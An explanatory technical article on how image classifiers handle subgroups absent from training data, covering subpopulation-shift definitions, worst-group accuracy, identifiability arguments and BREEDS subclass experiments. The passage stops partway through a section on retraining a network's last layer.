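# Attribute generalization: how models perform on subgroups missing from their training data

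## Subgroups, attributes and four kinds of subpopulation shift

Attribute generalization is the ability of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to handle a subgroup of inputs that had no examples in its training data. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Its training data contain landbirds over land and waterbirds over both land and water, but no landbirds over water. A user then submits a photograph of a woodpecker above a lake. The training data include woodpeckers in forests and lakes behind ducks, so only the combination is new. A classifier that relies on beaks and feet will label the photograph correctly, but one that relies on the water will label the woodpecker a waterbird. Its accuracy on the training data would not reveal this fault, because every bird over water in those data was a waterbird.

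*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) examined how well classifiers recognize new kinds of familiar things, such as new breeds of dog, and whether anything improves their performance. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made this one of four basic shifts in a benchmark called SubpopBench, and reported that methods which help with some of the other shifts gave no gain on this one. Whether an absent subgroup is the hardest shift for a classifier, and whether training methods and pretrained networks do so little to help, depends on exact definitions, because "absent" has more than one meaning.

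The class is what the model must predict, here the kind of bird. An attribute is a property of the input that does not define the class, such as the background of a photograph, the sex of a patient or the hospital that took an X-ray. A group is usually the set of examples that share a class and an attribute value. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) formed one group for each such pair, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The bird example comes from their Waterbirds dataset, which they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans, with 95% of the landbirds on land and 95% of the waterbirds over water. It has 4,795 training images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56.

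The standard Waterbirds dataset therefore contains about 184 landbirds over water. The gap in the opening example arises only if an experimenter removes them. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) removed each of the four groups in turn.

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the classifier f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, where the loss ℓ is a number for how wrong a prediction is:

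(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Each group affects this average in proportion to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images, so a classifier could get 40% of that group wrong and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues measured a very similar failure in their ERM model, which scored 97.3% on average on the Waterbirds test images, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but 60.0% on its worst group. For this reason, the usual metric in this field is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever test group the model handles worst. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, report it beside adjusted accuracy, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies. A group with no training examples has no effect on the ERM average, so the training loss stays the same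 whatever the classifier does with such inputs.

Engineers normally build an image classifier from a network already trained on a large general collection of images, a stage called pretraining. They keep the network's backbone, the layers that turn an image into a list of features, and add a new final layer for the task. They then continue training on the labelled task data, which is called fine-tuning. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a common image network. Researchers call a group, such as woodpeckers above lakes, unseen if it is missing from the fine-tuning data, though the pretraining images may well include it.

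### The same groups in different proportions

Let P_g be the distribution of examples within group g: all the pictures of landbirds over water that one might come across, say. Training and test data are then two mixtures of the same groups:

P_train = Σ_g α_g P_g

P_test = Σ_g β_g P_g

The weights α_g and β_g are the shares of each group, so they are never negative and each set sums to one. In a subpopulation shift, the α's and β's differ while every P_g stays the same, and recent work such as *ProME* (2026) still states the problem in this form. Keeping P_g fixed means, for example, that photographs of landbirds over water must follow the same distribution in both populations. A new camera that blurs every photograph would therefore be a different sort of problem, unless the camera is counted as an attribute. A weight can be zero, and Pan and colleagues explicitly allow for that in their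 model of training data.

Whoever trains the classifier seldom knows the test weights in advance. The cautious course is to prepare for the least favourable ones. With R_g(f) for the expected loss of f on group g, the aim is to find the f that minimizes

max over β of Σ_g β_g R_g(f)

For any given classifier, the sum is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. If the four groups have error rates of 1, 3, 10 and 40%, no mixture of them can have an error rate above 40%. The objective therefore simplifies to minimizing max_g R_g(f), the loss on the worst group.

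Sagawa and colleagues turned this into a training method, group DRO (for distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the largest group loss on the training set. They defined their groups over the training data, so each group had examples to measure. Yang and colleagues adopt the same objective but allow some α_g to be zero. A group absent from the training data still counts in the maximum, since the test data may contain it, but group DRO can't directly minimize that group's loss because there are no training examples to measure it on.

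### Splitting a prediction into three factors

A change of weights can take several forms. To tell them apart, Yang and colleagues divide each input x into core features, c, which determine the class whatever else is in the picture, and attributes, a. Bayes' theorem gives P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x). Putting the pair (c, a) in place of x, and splitting both P(c, a | y) and P(c, a) into a part for c and a part for a given c, turns this into

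P(y | x) = P(c | y)/P(c) × P(a | y, c)/P(a | c) × P(y)

The core-feature factor compares how common these features are in class y with how common they are overall. Webbed feet, for example, raise it for waterbirds. Yang and colleagues call this factor pointwise mutual information, though strictly that term means the logarithm of the ratio. The attribute factor compares how often the background occurs with class y with how often it occurs in general, given the same core features. P(y) is the frequency of the class. Yang and colleagues assume that the core-feature factor is the same in training and test, so any harm from the shift comes from the other two factors.

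For example, suppose that half the training images show waterbirds, and that 90% of the waterbirds and 10% of the landbirds are over water. Half of all the images then have water in them. If an image shows a bird over water that is too far away to identify, the core features carry no information and their factor is 1. The attribute factor for "waterbird" is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and multiplying both factors by the class probability gives 1 × 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. A classifier that gives this image a 90% chance of being a waterbird is therefore correct for the training population. In a test population where half the birds are still waterbirds but background and class are unrelated, the correct figure is 50%.

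When there are several attributes, Yang and colleagues multiply together one such ratio for each. This requires the attributes to be independent of one another, an assumption they take from *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). In real photographs, attributes such as background and weather are hardly independent.

### One table, changed four times

In this example, the test set has 1,000 images, 250 in each group. If the training set had the same size and composition, there would be no shift. In the other rows below, only the training set changes.

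| Training set | Landbird on land | Landbird over water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird over water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Spurious correlation | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Attribute imbalance | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Class imbalance | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| Attribute generalization | 500 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

In a spurious correlation, an attribute is associated with a class in training but not at test. This means p_train(a | y, c) is much larger than p_train(a | c), while the corresponding test probabilities are equal. The row in the table repeats the calculation above, which gave an attribute factor of 1.8 for waterbirds over water. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses the same proportions in its worked example, with subgroups making up 45, 5, 5 and 45% of the data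 in training and 25% each at test.

Under attribute imbalance, one attribute value is much rarer than another within a class in training, so that p_train(a | y, c) far exceeds p_train(a′ | y, c), but the two are equally common at test. Here 900 images show land and 100 show water. Yang and colleagues say that this lowers confidence on the rare attribute, but the formula does not imply this when the attribute is equally rare in both classes. Water makes up 10% of the landbird images, 10% of the waterbird images and 10% of the whole, so for the distant, unidentifiable bird the attribute factor is 0.1/0.1 = 1 and the rarity cancels out. If the classifier does badly on water images, the more likely reason is that it was trained on only 50 of them for each kind of bird.

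Class imbalance affects predictions only through P(y), the probability of each class. If the training set has 900 landbirds and 100 waterbirds, a model gives a bird it can't identify a 90% chance of being a landbird, whatever the background.

Attribute generalization is the case in which p_train(a | y, c) = 0 and p_test(a | y, c) > 0 for some attribute value a. The last row empties one cell and keeps the classes equal at 500 each. This also creates a correlation, since every picture with water now shows a waterbird. With two classes and two backgrounds, emptying one cell and leaving the other three filled always makes the background informative about the class. For "landbird" over water, the attribute factor is now zero. If the bird itself leaves any doubt about its class, the product is zero too, however much the bird looks like a landbird. Mahajan and colleagues make a similar point about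 predicting whole groups: a model that fits the training distribution gives an absent group a probability of zero. Real networks do not fit that distribution exactly, especially in regions where it has no data. The zero therefore shows the direction in which the training objective pushes a network, and experiments are needed to measure how far a given network moves in that direction.

Yang and colleagues derive the direction in which the classifier's confidence should err for the other three shifts, but not for attribute generalization. There they write only that the model has to generalize to the unseen attributes by learning robust core features and, citing Santurkar and colleagues, that this is "harder but more ubiquitous in real data". This claim does not follow from their definition, and only measurements can show whether the shift is harder.

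A shift in the weights does not always do harm. Pan and colleagues calculated adjusted accuracy for a grid of 49³ training mixtures of four groups, in an idealized model where the features follow bell curves. The balanced mixture scored 0.921, and the best tenth of mixtures, some of them far from balanced, scored above 0.918.

Real datasets rarely show only one of the shifts in the table. Yang and colleagues mark Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation, an attribute imbalance and a class imbalance, but classify each dataset by its dominant shift. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, give the example of iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where the test cameras are in new places and some animals are far more common than others. SubpopBench measures correlation and imbalance on numeric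 scales, but for attribute generalization it records only whether the test set contains a subgroup that training lacked. A dataset with one missing group in a hundred therefore counts the same as one where every group is new.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

Yang and colleagues state the condition p_train(a | y, c) = 0 for every unseen attribute value a, but do not specify whether it must hold for one class y or for all classes.

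If an attribute value is missing from training for only one class, the result is an unseen combination. In the landbird example, training includes both landbirds and water backgrounds, but no landbirds over water. Mahajan and colleagues count the class as an attribute and define their problem as one where every attribute value in the test data also occurs in training, and only the pairing is new.

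If it holds for every class, the attribute value itself is missing. Wiles and colleagues had already defined this case in 2021 as unseen data shift, with p_train(a = v) = 0 and p_test(a = v) > 0, and treated it as the extreme case of a scarce attribute value. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they also require training to contain at least two other values of the attribute, because a model trained on the same shapes in several colours has some evidence that colour is irrelevant. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a shape classifier trained on figures in red, yellow and other colours, then tested on blue ones. Deleting all the water backgrounds from the bird table, which leaves 500 landbirds and 500 waterbirds on land, would not meet this condition. Meeting it would require a third background, for example by training on land and water and testing on snow.

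When a combination of class and attribute is missing, the training data support a misleading rule, that water means waterbird, and the attribute factor for the correct class is zero. A missing attribute value, such as snow, creates no such rule. Snow never occurred with either class, so the factor is zero divided by zero, and the training distribution doesn't determine how a snowy background should affect the prediction.

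The unseen subclass fits the notation least well. In the example of Santurkar and colleagues, a model learns the class "dog" from poodles and terriers and then has to recognize a Dalmatian. Changing the breed also changes the dog, because the spots and build are part of what makes the animal look like a dog. It is therefore doubtful that the picture can be divided into core features and attributes, or that the core-feature factor is the same in training and test. Santurkar and colleagues also made the training and test subclasses entirely separate, so every test image comes from a new subgroup, whereas in the bird example three of the four groups appear in training.

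SubpopBench uses the term "attribute generalization" for different kinds of shift in three datasets, NICO++, ImageNetBG and Living17. NICO++ has 60 object classes in six settings, such as grass, rock and dim light. Yang and colleagues removed every class-setting pair with fewer than 75 images from its training data, so some combinations are unseen in training. ImageNetBG tests a model on backgrounds that did not occur in training. Living17, which comes from BREEDS, tests it on new subclasses, and Yang and colleagues note that it is difficult to say what an "attribute" would be there. Because neither ImageNetBG nor Living17 has attribute labels, their only groups are the classes. "Worst-group accuracy" on these two datasets is therefore accuracy on the worst class, so poor performance on a single subclass or background can go unnoticed.

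Other papers define subpopulation shift differently. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) lists class imbalance, attribute imbalance and spurious correlation as kinds of subpopulation shift, but not the unseen case. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, uses "subpopulation shift" when the same domains (hospitals, regions, and so on) appear in training and test in different proportions, and "domain generalization" when the test domains are entirely new. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) likewise uses "domain shift" for a tumour dataset with three hospitals in training and a fourth at test. That fourth hospital is an unseen value under Wiles and colleagues' definition. A fair amount of the evidence on unseen values is therefore in papers that never use the term "attribute generalization".

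The senses also call for different remedies, and a result about one may not apply to another. To classify the woodpecker above the lake correctly, a method has to undo a correlation, and the training data include pictures of woodpeckers and pictures of lakes. Accuracy at the new hospital depends on how many other hospitals were in the training data and how much they varied. Accuracy on the Dalmatian depends on how much it has in common with poodles and terriers, and reweighting the poodle images cannot supply the missing examples of spotted dogs.

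## Theory: what can be learned about a group with no training examples

When a group is scarce in the training data, the standard remedy is importance weighting, which gives its examples more weight. The weight for group g is its share of the test population divided by its share of the training data, β_g/α_g. If 10 of 1,000 training photographs show landbirds over water, but a quarter of the photographs in use will, the weight is 0.25/0.01 = 25. This makes training noisy, because ten photographs account for a quarter of the training objective. If the classifier's true error rate on the group is 40%, an estimate from ten photographs has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes this large variance as a weakness of the method even where the weights exist. Still, the estimate is right on average, and it improves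 with more photographs.

With one such photograph in the thousand, the weight would be 250. With none, it would be 0.25/0, which is undefined, and there would be no photograph to apply it to. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example in which importance weighting can't correct a training sample that contains no women to match a population that includes them.

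*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected weighted training loss equals the expected test loss for every classifier if the training distribution covers every part of the test distribution. If part of the test distribution is missing from training, and the loss on each example is positive, as cross-entropy loss is, the expected weighted training loss is lower than the expected test loss for every classifier. The difference is the missing group's share of the test distribution multiplied by the average loss on that group.

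Suppose a classifier is trained on the earlier training set, which has no landbirds over water, and tested on a set with the four groups in equal shares. It misclassifies 1% of landbirds on land, 2% of each waterbird group and 90% of landbirds over water. Its weighted training error is 1.25%, while its test error is 23.75%. The 22.5-point difference is the missing group's 90% error rate multiplied by its one-quarter share of the test set. The worst-group training objective also leaves out the missing group, so its value is 2%.

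Minimizing an objective that is too low can still lead to the right classifier. Fang and colleagues showed this with points in a grid of four squares, where the training data covered only the two squares on the left. In one version of the problem, the boundary learned on the left also separated the classes on the right, and importance weighting worked well. In another version, importance weighting failed completely. Their own method succeeded in both, but it used one labelled example from each square, including the two missing from training, so those two groups were no longer unseen.

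### Two labelling rules, one training set

The failure in the grid is one case of a general argument that can be made with two features. Let c be the bird's shape (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and a the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). A linear classifier adds up weighted features and a constant, and here it answers "waterbird" if the total is positive. The shape rule uses the score c. The either-cue rule uses c + a + 1, so it answers "waterbird" if the bird has a waterbird's shape or the background is water.

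| Group | Training images | c | a | Shape rule: c | Either-cue rule: c + a + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 500 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Waterbird on land | 250 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Waterbird over water | 250 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Landbird over water | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Both rules classify all 1,000 training images correctly, but they give opposite answers for landbirds over water. The true labels could follow either the shape rule or the either-cue rule, and the training data would be the same in both cases, because the rules agree on every group that occurs in training. A learning method that receives only these data must therefore produce the same classifier in both cases (or, if the method involves chance, each classifier with the same probability). Every photograph in the missing group has opposite labels in the two cases, so the classifier's error rates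 on that group add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or higher. More training photographs from the same groups would not help, because the two rules would agree on those too.

We reject the either-cue world because we know that a woodpecker doesn't change species when it flies over a lake. That knowledge comes from outside the training data, and in other problems nobody has it. For example, the records for two drugs might cover only patients who took neither or just one, none of whom came to harm. These records fit the rules "always safe" and "dangerous together" equally well, so they don't prove that the combination is safe. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the general principle that unless some assumption connects the training and test distributions, a predictor can be perfect on everything observed and arbitrary elsewhere.

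One way to add an assumption is to restrict the candidate rules. *Engression* (2023) measures the remaining ambiguity as the largest disagreement outside the training region between two candidate functions that agree perfectly inside it. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that no such disagreement is possible if the candidates are linear combinations of fixed functions that are linearly independent on the training region.

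In the bird example, suppose that the true label, written as −1 or +1, is exactly w₁c + w₂a + b. The three groups in training then give three equations:

−w₁ − w₂ + b = −1

w₁ − w₂ + b = 1

w₁ + w₂ + b = 1

The only solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = 0, which is the shape rule. If the candidates may also include a term for the product ca, there are four unknowns and only three equations, so the missing group can have either label. The prediction for the missing group therefore depends on the assumption that shape and background contribute separately, with no interaction. Mahajan and colleagues build their method on a more flexible form of this additive assumption.

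### When the training data identify the core features

Yang and colleagues instead assume that some core features determine the class in both training and test data. This assumption helps only if the training data are enough to identify those features. Suppose that either shape or background alone determines the class. In the table, land appears behind both kinds of bird, so background can't determine the class. Shape fits all three groups, so it must also determine the class in the missing one.

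If waterbirds on land are also missing from the training data, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is over water, so shape and background both predict the class perfectly. More photographs of this kind cannot show which feature matters, so the outcome depends on which boundary the training method favours. Many linear methods favour the one farthest from the training examples. Suppose shape is −1 for landbirds and +1 for waterbirds, while background is −s for land and +s for water, where s is the strength of the background feature relative to shape. The farthest boundary then gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of s, so a landbird over water scores −1 + s². When s = 0.5, the score is −0.75 and the bird is classified correctly, but when s = 2, the score is +3 and it is misclassified as a waterbird.

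In practice the core features are noisy too. For example, a classifier might be able to identify the class from shape in 85% of photographs, while the background matches the class in 90%. In data from a single source, background then looks like the better predictor. Zhao explains why data from several sources, or environments, can correct this impression. If the background matches the class 90% of the time at one camera site and 60% at another, while shape stays at 85%, comparing the sites shows that the relation between shape and class is the stable one. If the background matches the class 90% of the time at every site, the data contain no sign that this could change.

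Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, made this idea precise for a model in which all variables follow bell curves and the label depends linearly on the core features. Their separation parameter γ measures how much the average of a misleading feature, given the core features, differs between environments. When γ is zero, the core features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A positive γ is not enough, because the environments must also differ along every misleading direction. For example, comparing two sites with different backgrounds but the same camera gives no information about the camera. The averages from n environments can differ along at most n − 1 independent directions, so ten misleading directions require at least eleven environments under this condition. For one class of shifts, they found that the number of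 examples needed per environment grows as 1/γ², so halving the separation quadruples the data required.

They also constructed problems in which the data determine the core features but no fast algorithm can find them. An exhaustive search can find them from a moderate number of examples, but a fast algorithm that did so would contradict an assumption that a related search problem is hard. This worst-case result depends on that assumption, so it doesn't show that ordinary photographs pose such a problem. It does mean that a method's failure doesn't prove the data lacked the necessary information.

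Even a classifier that relies only on core features needs training examples that contain them, and comparing environments doesn't add features missing from those examples, such as a Dalmatian's spots.

### Unlabelled photographs of the missing group

Unlabelled photographs of the missing group are sometimes available. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem describing a case where a learner needs such data. Its two possible test populations share a labelling rule but consist of different points. A learner that must choose from a fixed set of classifiers, and that doesn't use unlabelled test data, can't guarantee a low error on both populations, however many labelled training examples it has.

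Unlabelled data are not sufficient, however, because the photographs look the same whichever rule is true. A classical bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao sets out, shows how much remains open:

test error ≤ training error + d/2 + λ

The term λ is small if a single classifier can do well on both populations. The term d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate classifiers, between a pair's disagreement rates in training and at test. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate d, since disagreement doesn't depend on the true labels. In the bird example, the shape rule and the either-cue rule never disagree in training but disagree on 25% of the test images. No other pair gives a larger difference, so d/2 is 0.25. If the shape rule is true, it is correct on both populations, so λ is zero. The bound for the either-cue rule is then 0 + 0.25 + 0 = 25%, which equals its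 actual test error because it gets every landbird over water wrong.

To do better, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, assume something about how the photographs are arranged. They divide the training and test populations into matched pieces of the same class, S_i and T_i. For example, S_i could be all the landbirds in training, which are on land, and T_i all the landbirds at test, half of them over water. A "teacher" classifier, trained on the labelled data, must choose the true class on each S_i more often than any other class, by a margin of at least γ (unrelated to the separation parameter above). It may be entirely wrong on the test pieces. Each T_i's share of the test population may be at most r times S_i's share of the training population. This ratio is finite even for a missing group, because landbirds over water now belong to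 a piece whose partner, the landbirds on land, does appear in training.

The method then assumes that small alterations to a photograph, such as a new crop or a change of colour, should not change its class. Two photographs are neighbours if they can be altered to produce the same image. The method considers only classifiers that change their answer under such alterations for at most a small share μ of photographs, and picks the one that agrees best with the teacher on the training population. The true labelling must also meet this limit.

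The expansion condition requires the photographs in each matched pair to be well connected. When S_i and T_i have equal weight, any set that makes up at most half of the combined piece must, together with its neighbours, be at least c times as large, for some c above 1, or fill the whole piece. If c is 1.5 and a classifier labels a tenth of the landbirds as waterbirds, that tenth and its neighbours make up at least 15% of the landbirds, so at least 5% are correctly labelled birds right next to mislabelled ones. Small alterations to such neighbouring photographs change the classifier's answer, and the limit μ allows very little of this. The classifier must therefore give nearly all the landbirds in most pieces the same label, and the teacher's majority answer on the training side ensures that this label is correct.

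Under these conditions, Cai and colleagues proved that

test error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ

With c = 1.5, r = 1 and γ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 50μ. If alterations change the true class of at most 0.1% of photographs, the test error is at most 5%. If they change the true class of up to 2%, the bound rises to 100%.

The guarantee also fails if no chain of neighbours leads from landbirds on land to landbirds over water. The landbirds over water make up a quarter of the combined piece, and without outside neighbours this quarter doesn't expand. A third collection of unlabelled photographs, such as landbirds on beaches and riverbanks, can sometimes connect the two groups. Cai and colleagues proved a similar bound for that case, provided the third collection covers both populations and itself satisfies the expansion condition.

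They tested the approach on ENTITY-30, a task from BREEDS in which the test images show new subclasses of 30 broad classes. All the classifiers started from a network pretrained without labels, in the hope that its features would place related subclasses close together. Training on the labelled images alone gave 56.7% accuracy on the new subclasses. FixMatch, which trains a classifier to give consistent answers on unlabelled images, raised this to 72.6%, while two methods that try to make the training and test features similar reached 61.0% and 64.0%. Despite this large gain, FixMatch was still less accurate on the new subclasses than on the familiar ones, where it scored 90.9%. The experiment did not measure whether the expansion condition held. FixMatch also trained on unlabelled images of the new subclasses, which a classifier wouldn't have if it first encountered a new group after training.

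### Attribute values outside the training range

In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked what can be determined from a single unlabelled photograph with a new attribute value. In their model, hidden core and changing variables produce the image, and the image determines the values of both. The class depends only on the core variables, whose values must occur in the training data. The changing variables, such as background or camera angle, may take values far from any in the training data.

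Some changes affect every pixel, as a new camera angle does. For these "dense" shifts, Kong and colleagues require a smooth relation between hidden variables and image, with a smooth inverse, and a closed and bounded set of training images. The core variables must have finitely many possible values, and the changing variables must have a continuous density for each of them. The new value must also lie close enough to the training range:

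distance from the training range ≤ D/(2J)

D is the smallest gap, measured at the edge of the training range, between images that share the photograph's core value and images with a different one. J is an upper limit on how fast an image changes as the hidden variables change. If D is 10 and J is 2, the new value may lie at most 2.5 units outside the range, so the image can move at most 5 units, which is half of D.

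"Sparse" shifts, such as a new background behind an unchanged bird, can be any distance from the training data. The changing variables must affect only a limited number of pixels, or only pixels that the core variables do not affect. The remaining pixels must be enough to determine the core variables, and must depend on one another in a way that identifies them as parts of one object. Pasted images like those in Waterbirds come close to meeting these conditions. In a real photograph, snow also changes the light on the bird, so the shift is partly dense.

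Both theorems concern a method that models the whole training distribution exactly and then adapts to the new photograph, which standard training does not do. Kong and colleagues tested an approximation of this method on artificial data with two classes, using 10,000 training points and one new point in each of 50 runs. The approximation was right in 69 to 78% of runs under dense shifts and 70 to 76% under sparse ones, while a classifier trained only on the original data scored between 45 and 59%. These results support the claim that adapting helps, but with only 50 runs, each figure has a standard error of about six points, so the experiment can't confirm that distance matters for dense shifts and not for sparse ones.

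### Unseen combinations compared with unseen values

Several theorems about new combinations require each component to occur somewhere in training. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) considers inputs with two components, where training covers three of four blocks of combinations and the test data may also come from the fourth. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) considers predicting the effect of switching off two genes together, given cells in which only one was switched off. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) allows some interaction between the components, but only in a restricted mathematical form, and it also covers only new combinations of values that occur in training.

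Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, compared unseen combinations with unseen values in image generation. Their example is a peacock eating ice cream, when the training images include peacocks and animals eating ice cream but no peacock eating ice cream. They assume that the combination can occur in the world, that an image's features determine whether each description applies, and that whether an image entered the training data depends only on the descriptions. If no feature bears on both descriptions, the training data determine the full distribution of the missing images. If the descriptions share a feature, such as the beak, the data generally do not determine that distribution, but a program can still generate some valid examples when at least one form of the shared feature occurs with each description. If the training data contain no peacocks,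 a program cannot generate one.

A program can classify a photograph of a woodpecker in snow without being able to draw snow, as long as the snow leaves the woodpecker's features recognizable, as Kong and colleagues assume. Handling an unseen value therefore requires an assumption about how that value affects the image. For an unseen combination of values, the program can learn each value's effect from the training data, and the remaining question is whether the values interact. By this reasoning, an unseen combination should be easier to handle than an unseen value.

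The prediction applies to methods that learn the effects of class and background separately. Standard training may reverse the order because removing one combination of class and background, unlike removing a background from every class, leaves a misleading correlation in the training data. A fair experiment would keep the classes and the number of training images fixed, and compare accuracy on one removed combination with accuracy on a background removed from every class. It would make this comparison both for standard training and for a method that models class and background separately.

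## The BREEDS experiments: new subclasses of familiar classes

Testing a classifier on new kinds of familiar things requires photographs labelled at two levels, such as "dog" and "papillon". ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, already has the lower level, because many of its 1,000 classes are single breeds or species. Santurkar and colleagues built the four BREEDS tasks by grouping these narrow classes into broad ones, called superclasses. The model has to predict the superclass, and the original ImageNet classes serve as the subclasses.

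The grouping comes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. Things with related meanings don't always look alike, so Santurkar and colleagues first edited the tree by hand to group things by appearance. They then chose a level of the tree, made each node at that level a superclass, and split the ImageNet classes below it at random. Half went into the training set (the source) and half into the test set (the target).

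| Task | Classes to predict | Subclasses per class in training | New subclasses per class at test | Examples of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 | 10 | bird, garment |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 | 4 | insect, footwear |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 | 2 | dog, ape |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 | 2 | ball, chair |

In Living-17, the training images for "dog" show bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the target images show Great Pyrenees and papillons. For "ape", the model trains on gibbons and orangutans and is tested on gorillas and chimpanzees. The training labels give only the broad class, not the breed or species. Wolves, foxes, domestic cats and monkeys are separate classes, so classifying a Great Pyrenees as a wolf is an error. ImageNet has about 1,300 training and 50 test photographs of each narrow class, so Living-17 has about 44,000 training images and 1,700 target test images, 100 for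 each of its 17 classes.

Source and target photographs all come from ImageNet, so a fall in accuracy can't be due to a new camera or a new way of labelling. This control is the main strength of the design, but it also limits every BREEDS result to ImageNet photographs. The tasks have no attribute labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model got a Great Pyrenees wrong because of its coat, its build or where it was photographed.

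### People on the same task

A random split could make the task impossible, because two kinds of ape may not look enough like two others. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tested whether people could do it. Participants saw photographs of source subclasses from two superclasses, then sorted more photographs, from both source and target subclasses, into those superclasses. They were only slightly less accurate on the target subclasses than on the source ones. DenseNet-121, the best of the networks, lost more accuracy than people did when choosing between the same pairs of superclasses.

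The human result shows that the target photographs contain enough information to classify them, but not that the source photographs are enough to learn from, because most adults had already seen a gorilla and the networks' training data had no gorillas. The two-way choice is also much easier than the full task, since a random guess is right half the time with two classes and 6% of the time with 17. Only 21 of the 136 possible pairs of Living-17 classes consist of two mammals, so a typical pair is more like "dog or beetle" than "dog or wolf".

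### How far accuracy falls

Santurkar and colleagues trained several standard networks from scratch, and in most cases accuracy fell by more than 30% between the source and target subclasses. Training from scratch matters because a network pretrained on ImageNet would already have seen the supposedly new subclasses. Networks that did better on the source subclasses generally did better on the target ones too, but small differences in source accuracy were a weak guide to target accuracy. On Living-17, a ResNet-50 scored 92.40% on the source and 58.22% on the target, while the smaller ResNet-18 scored 92.01% and 58.21%.

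Two later studies of training methods repeated the standard training as a baseline. They are *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift* (Mukherjee, Garg and Roy, 2021) and *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024). All figures below are for a ResNet-18.

| Task | Study | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
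|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | Santurkar and colleagues | 92.01 | 58.21 | 33.80 |
| Living-17 | Mukherjee and colleagues | 92.30 | 57.02 | 35.28 |
| Living-17 | Zeng and colleagues | 85.15 | 46.31 | 38.84 |
| Non-living-26 | Mukherjee and colleagues | 88.30 | 42.06 | 46.24 |
| Non-living-26 | Zeng and colleagues | 79.76 | 36.06 | 43.70 |
| Entity-30 | Mukherjee and colleagues | 88.00 | 49.62 | 38.38 |
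| Entity-30 | Zeng and colleagues | 79.05 | 42.35 | 36.70 |
| Entity-13 | Zeng and colleagues | 84.37 | 56.04 | 28.33 |

The large drop is clearly reproducible, but the absolute scores are less so. On Living-17, the baseline of Zeng and colleagues scores about 12 points lower on the target subclasses than that of Santurkar and colleagues, although both used the same type of network and Zeng and colleagues followed the BREEDS training settings. A new method should therefore be compared only with the baseline from its own study.

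The smallest drop is on Entity-13, where each class has ten subclasses in training instead of two or four. More variety in training may well help, but Entity-13 also has fewer and broader classes, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

Many of the mistakes are between similar classes. Zeng and colleagues also sorted the 17 classes of Living-17 into birds, amphibians, reptiles, arthropods and mammals. Their baseline chose the right group for 78.35% of the target images, but the right class for only 46.31%. So roughly 60% of its errors were between classes in the same group, such as mistaking a dog for a wolf.

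Accuracy also depends on which subclasses are used for training and which for testing. Mukherjee and colleagues kept the Living-17 training set and made two alternative target sets, on which their baseline scored 53.54% and 53.04%, compared with 57.02% on the original. In a smaller dataset of their own, they trained on one set of subclasses and tested on the other, then swapped the two. Target accuracy was 49.53% in one direction and 55.47% in the other. Some of that dataset's difficulty comes from their choice of subclasses. For "big fish", one version trains on three kinds of shark and tests on stingrays, grey whales and killer whales. Santurkar and colleagues had prepared "good" and "bad" splits of their tasks as well as the random one. With 1,700 test images, sampling the photographs adds a standard error of about 1.2 points to a Living-17 score, so the choice of subclasses can matter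 more than the choice of photographs.

### Retraining the last layer

A network can fail on papillons because its backbone has no features that distinguish them from foxes, or because its last layer uses those features badly. From the backbone's features φ(x) for an image x, the last layer computes a score for each class k,

w_k · φ(x) + b_k

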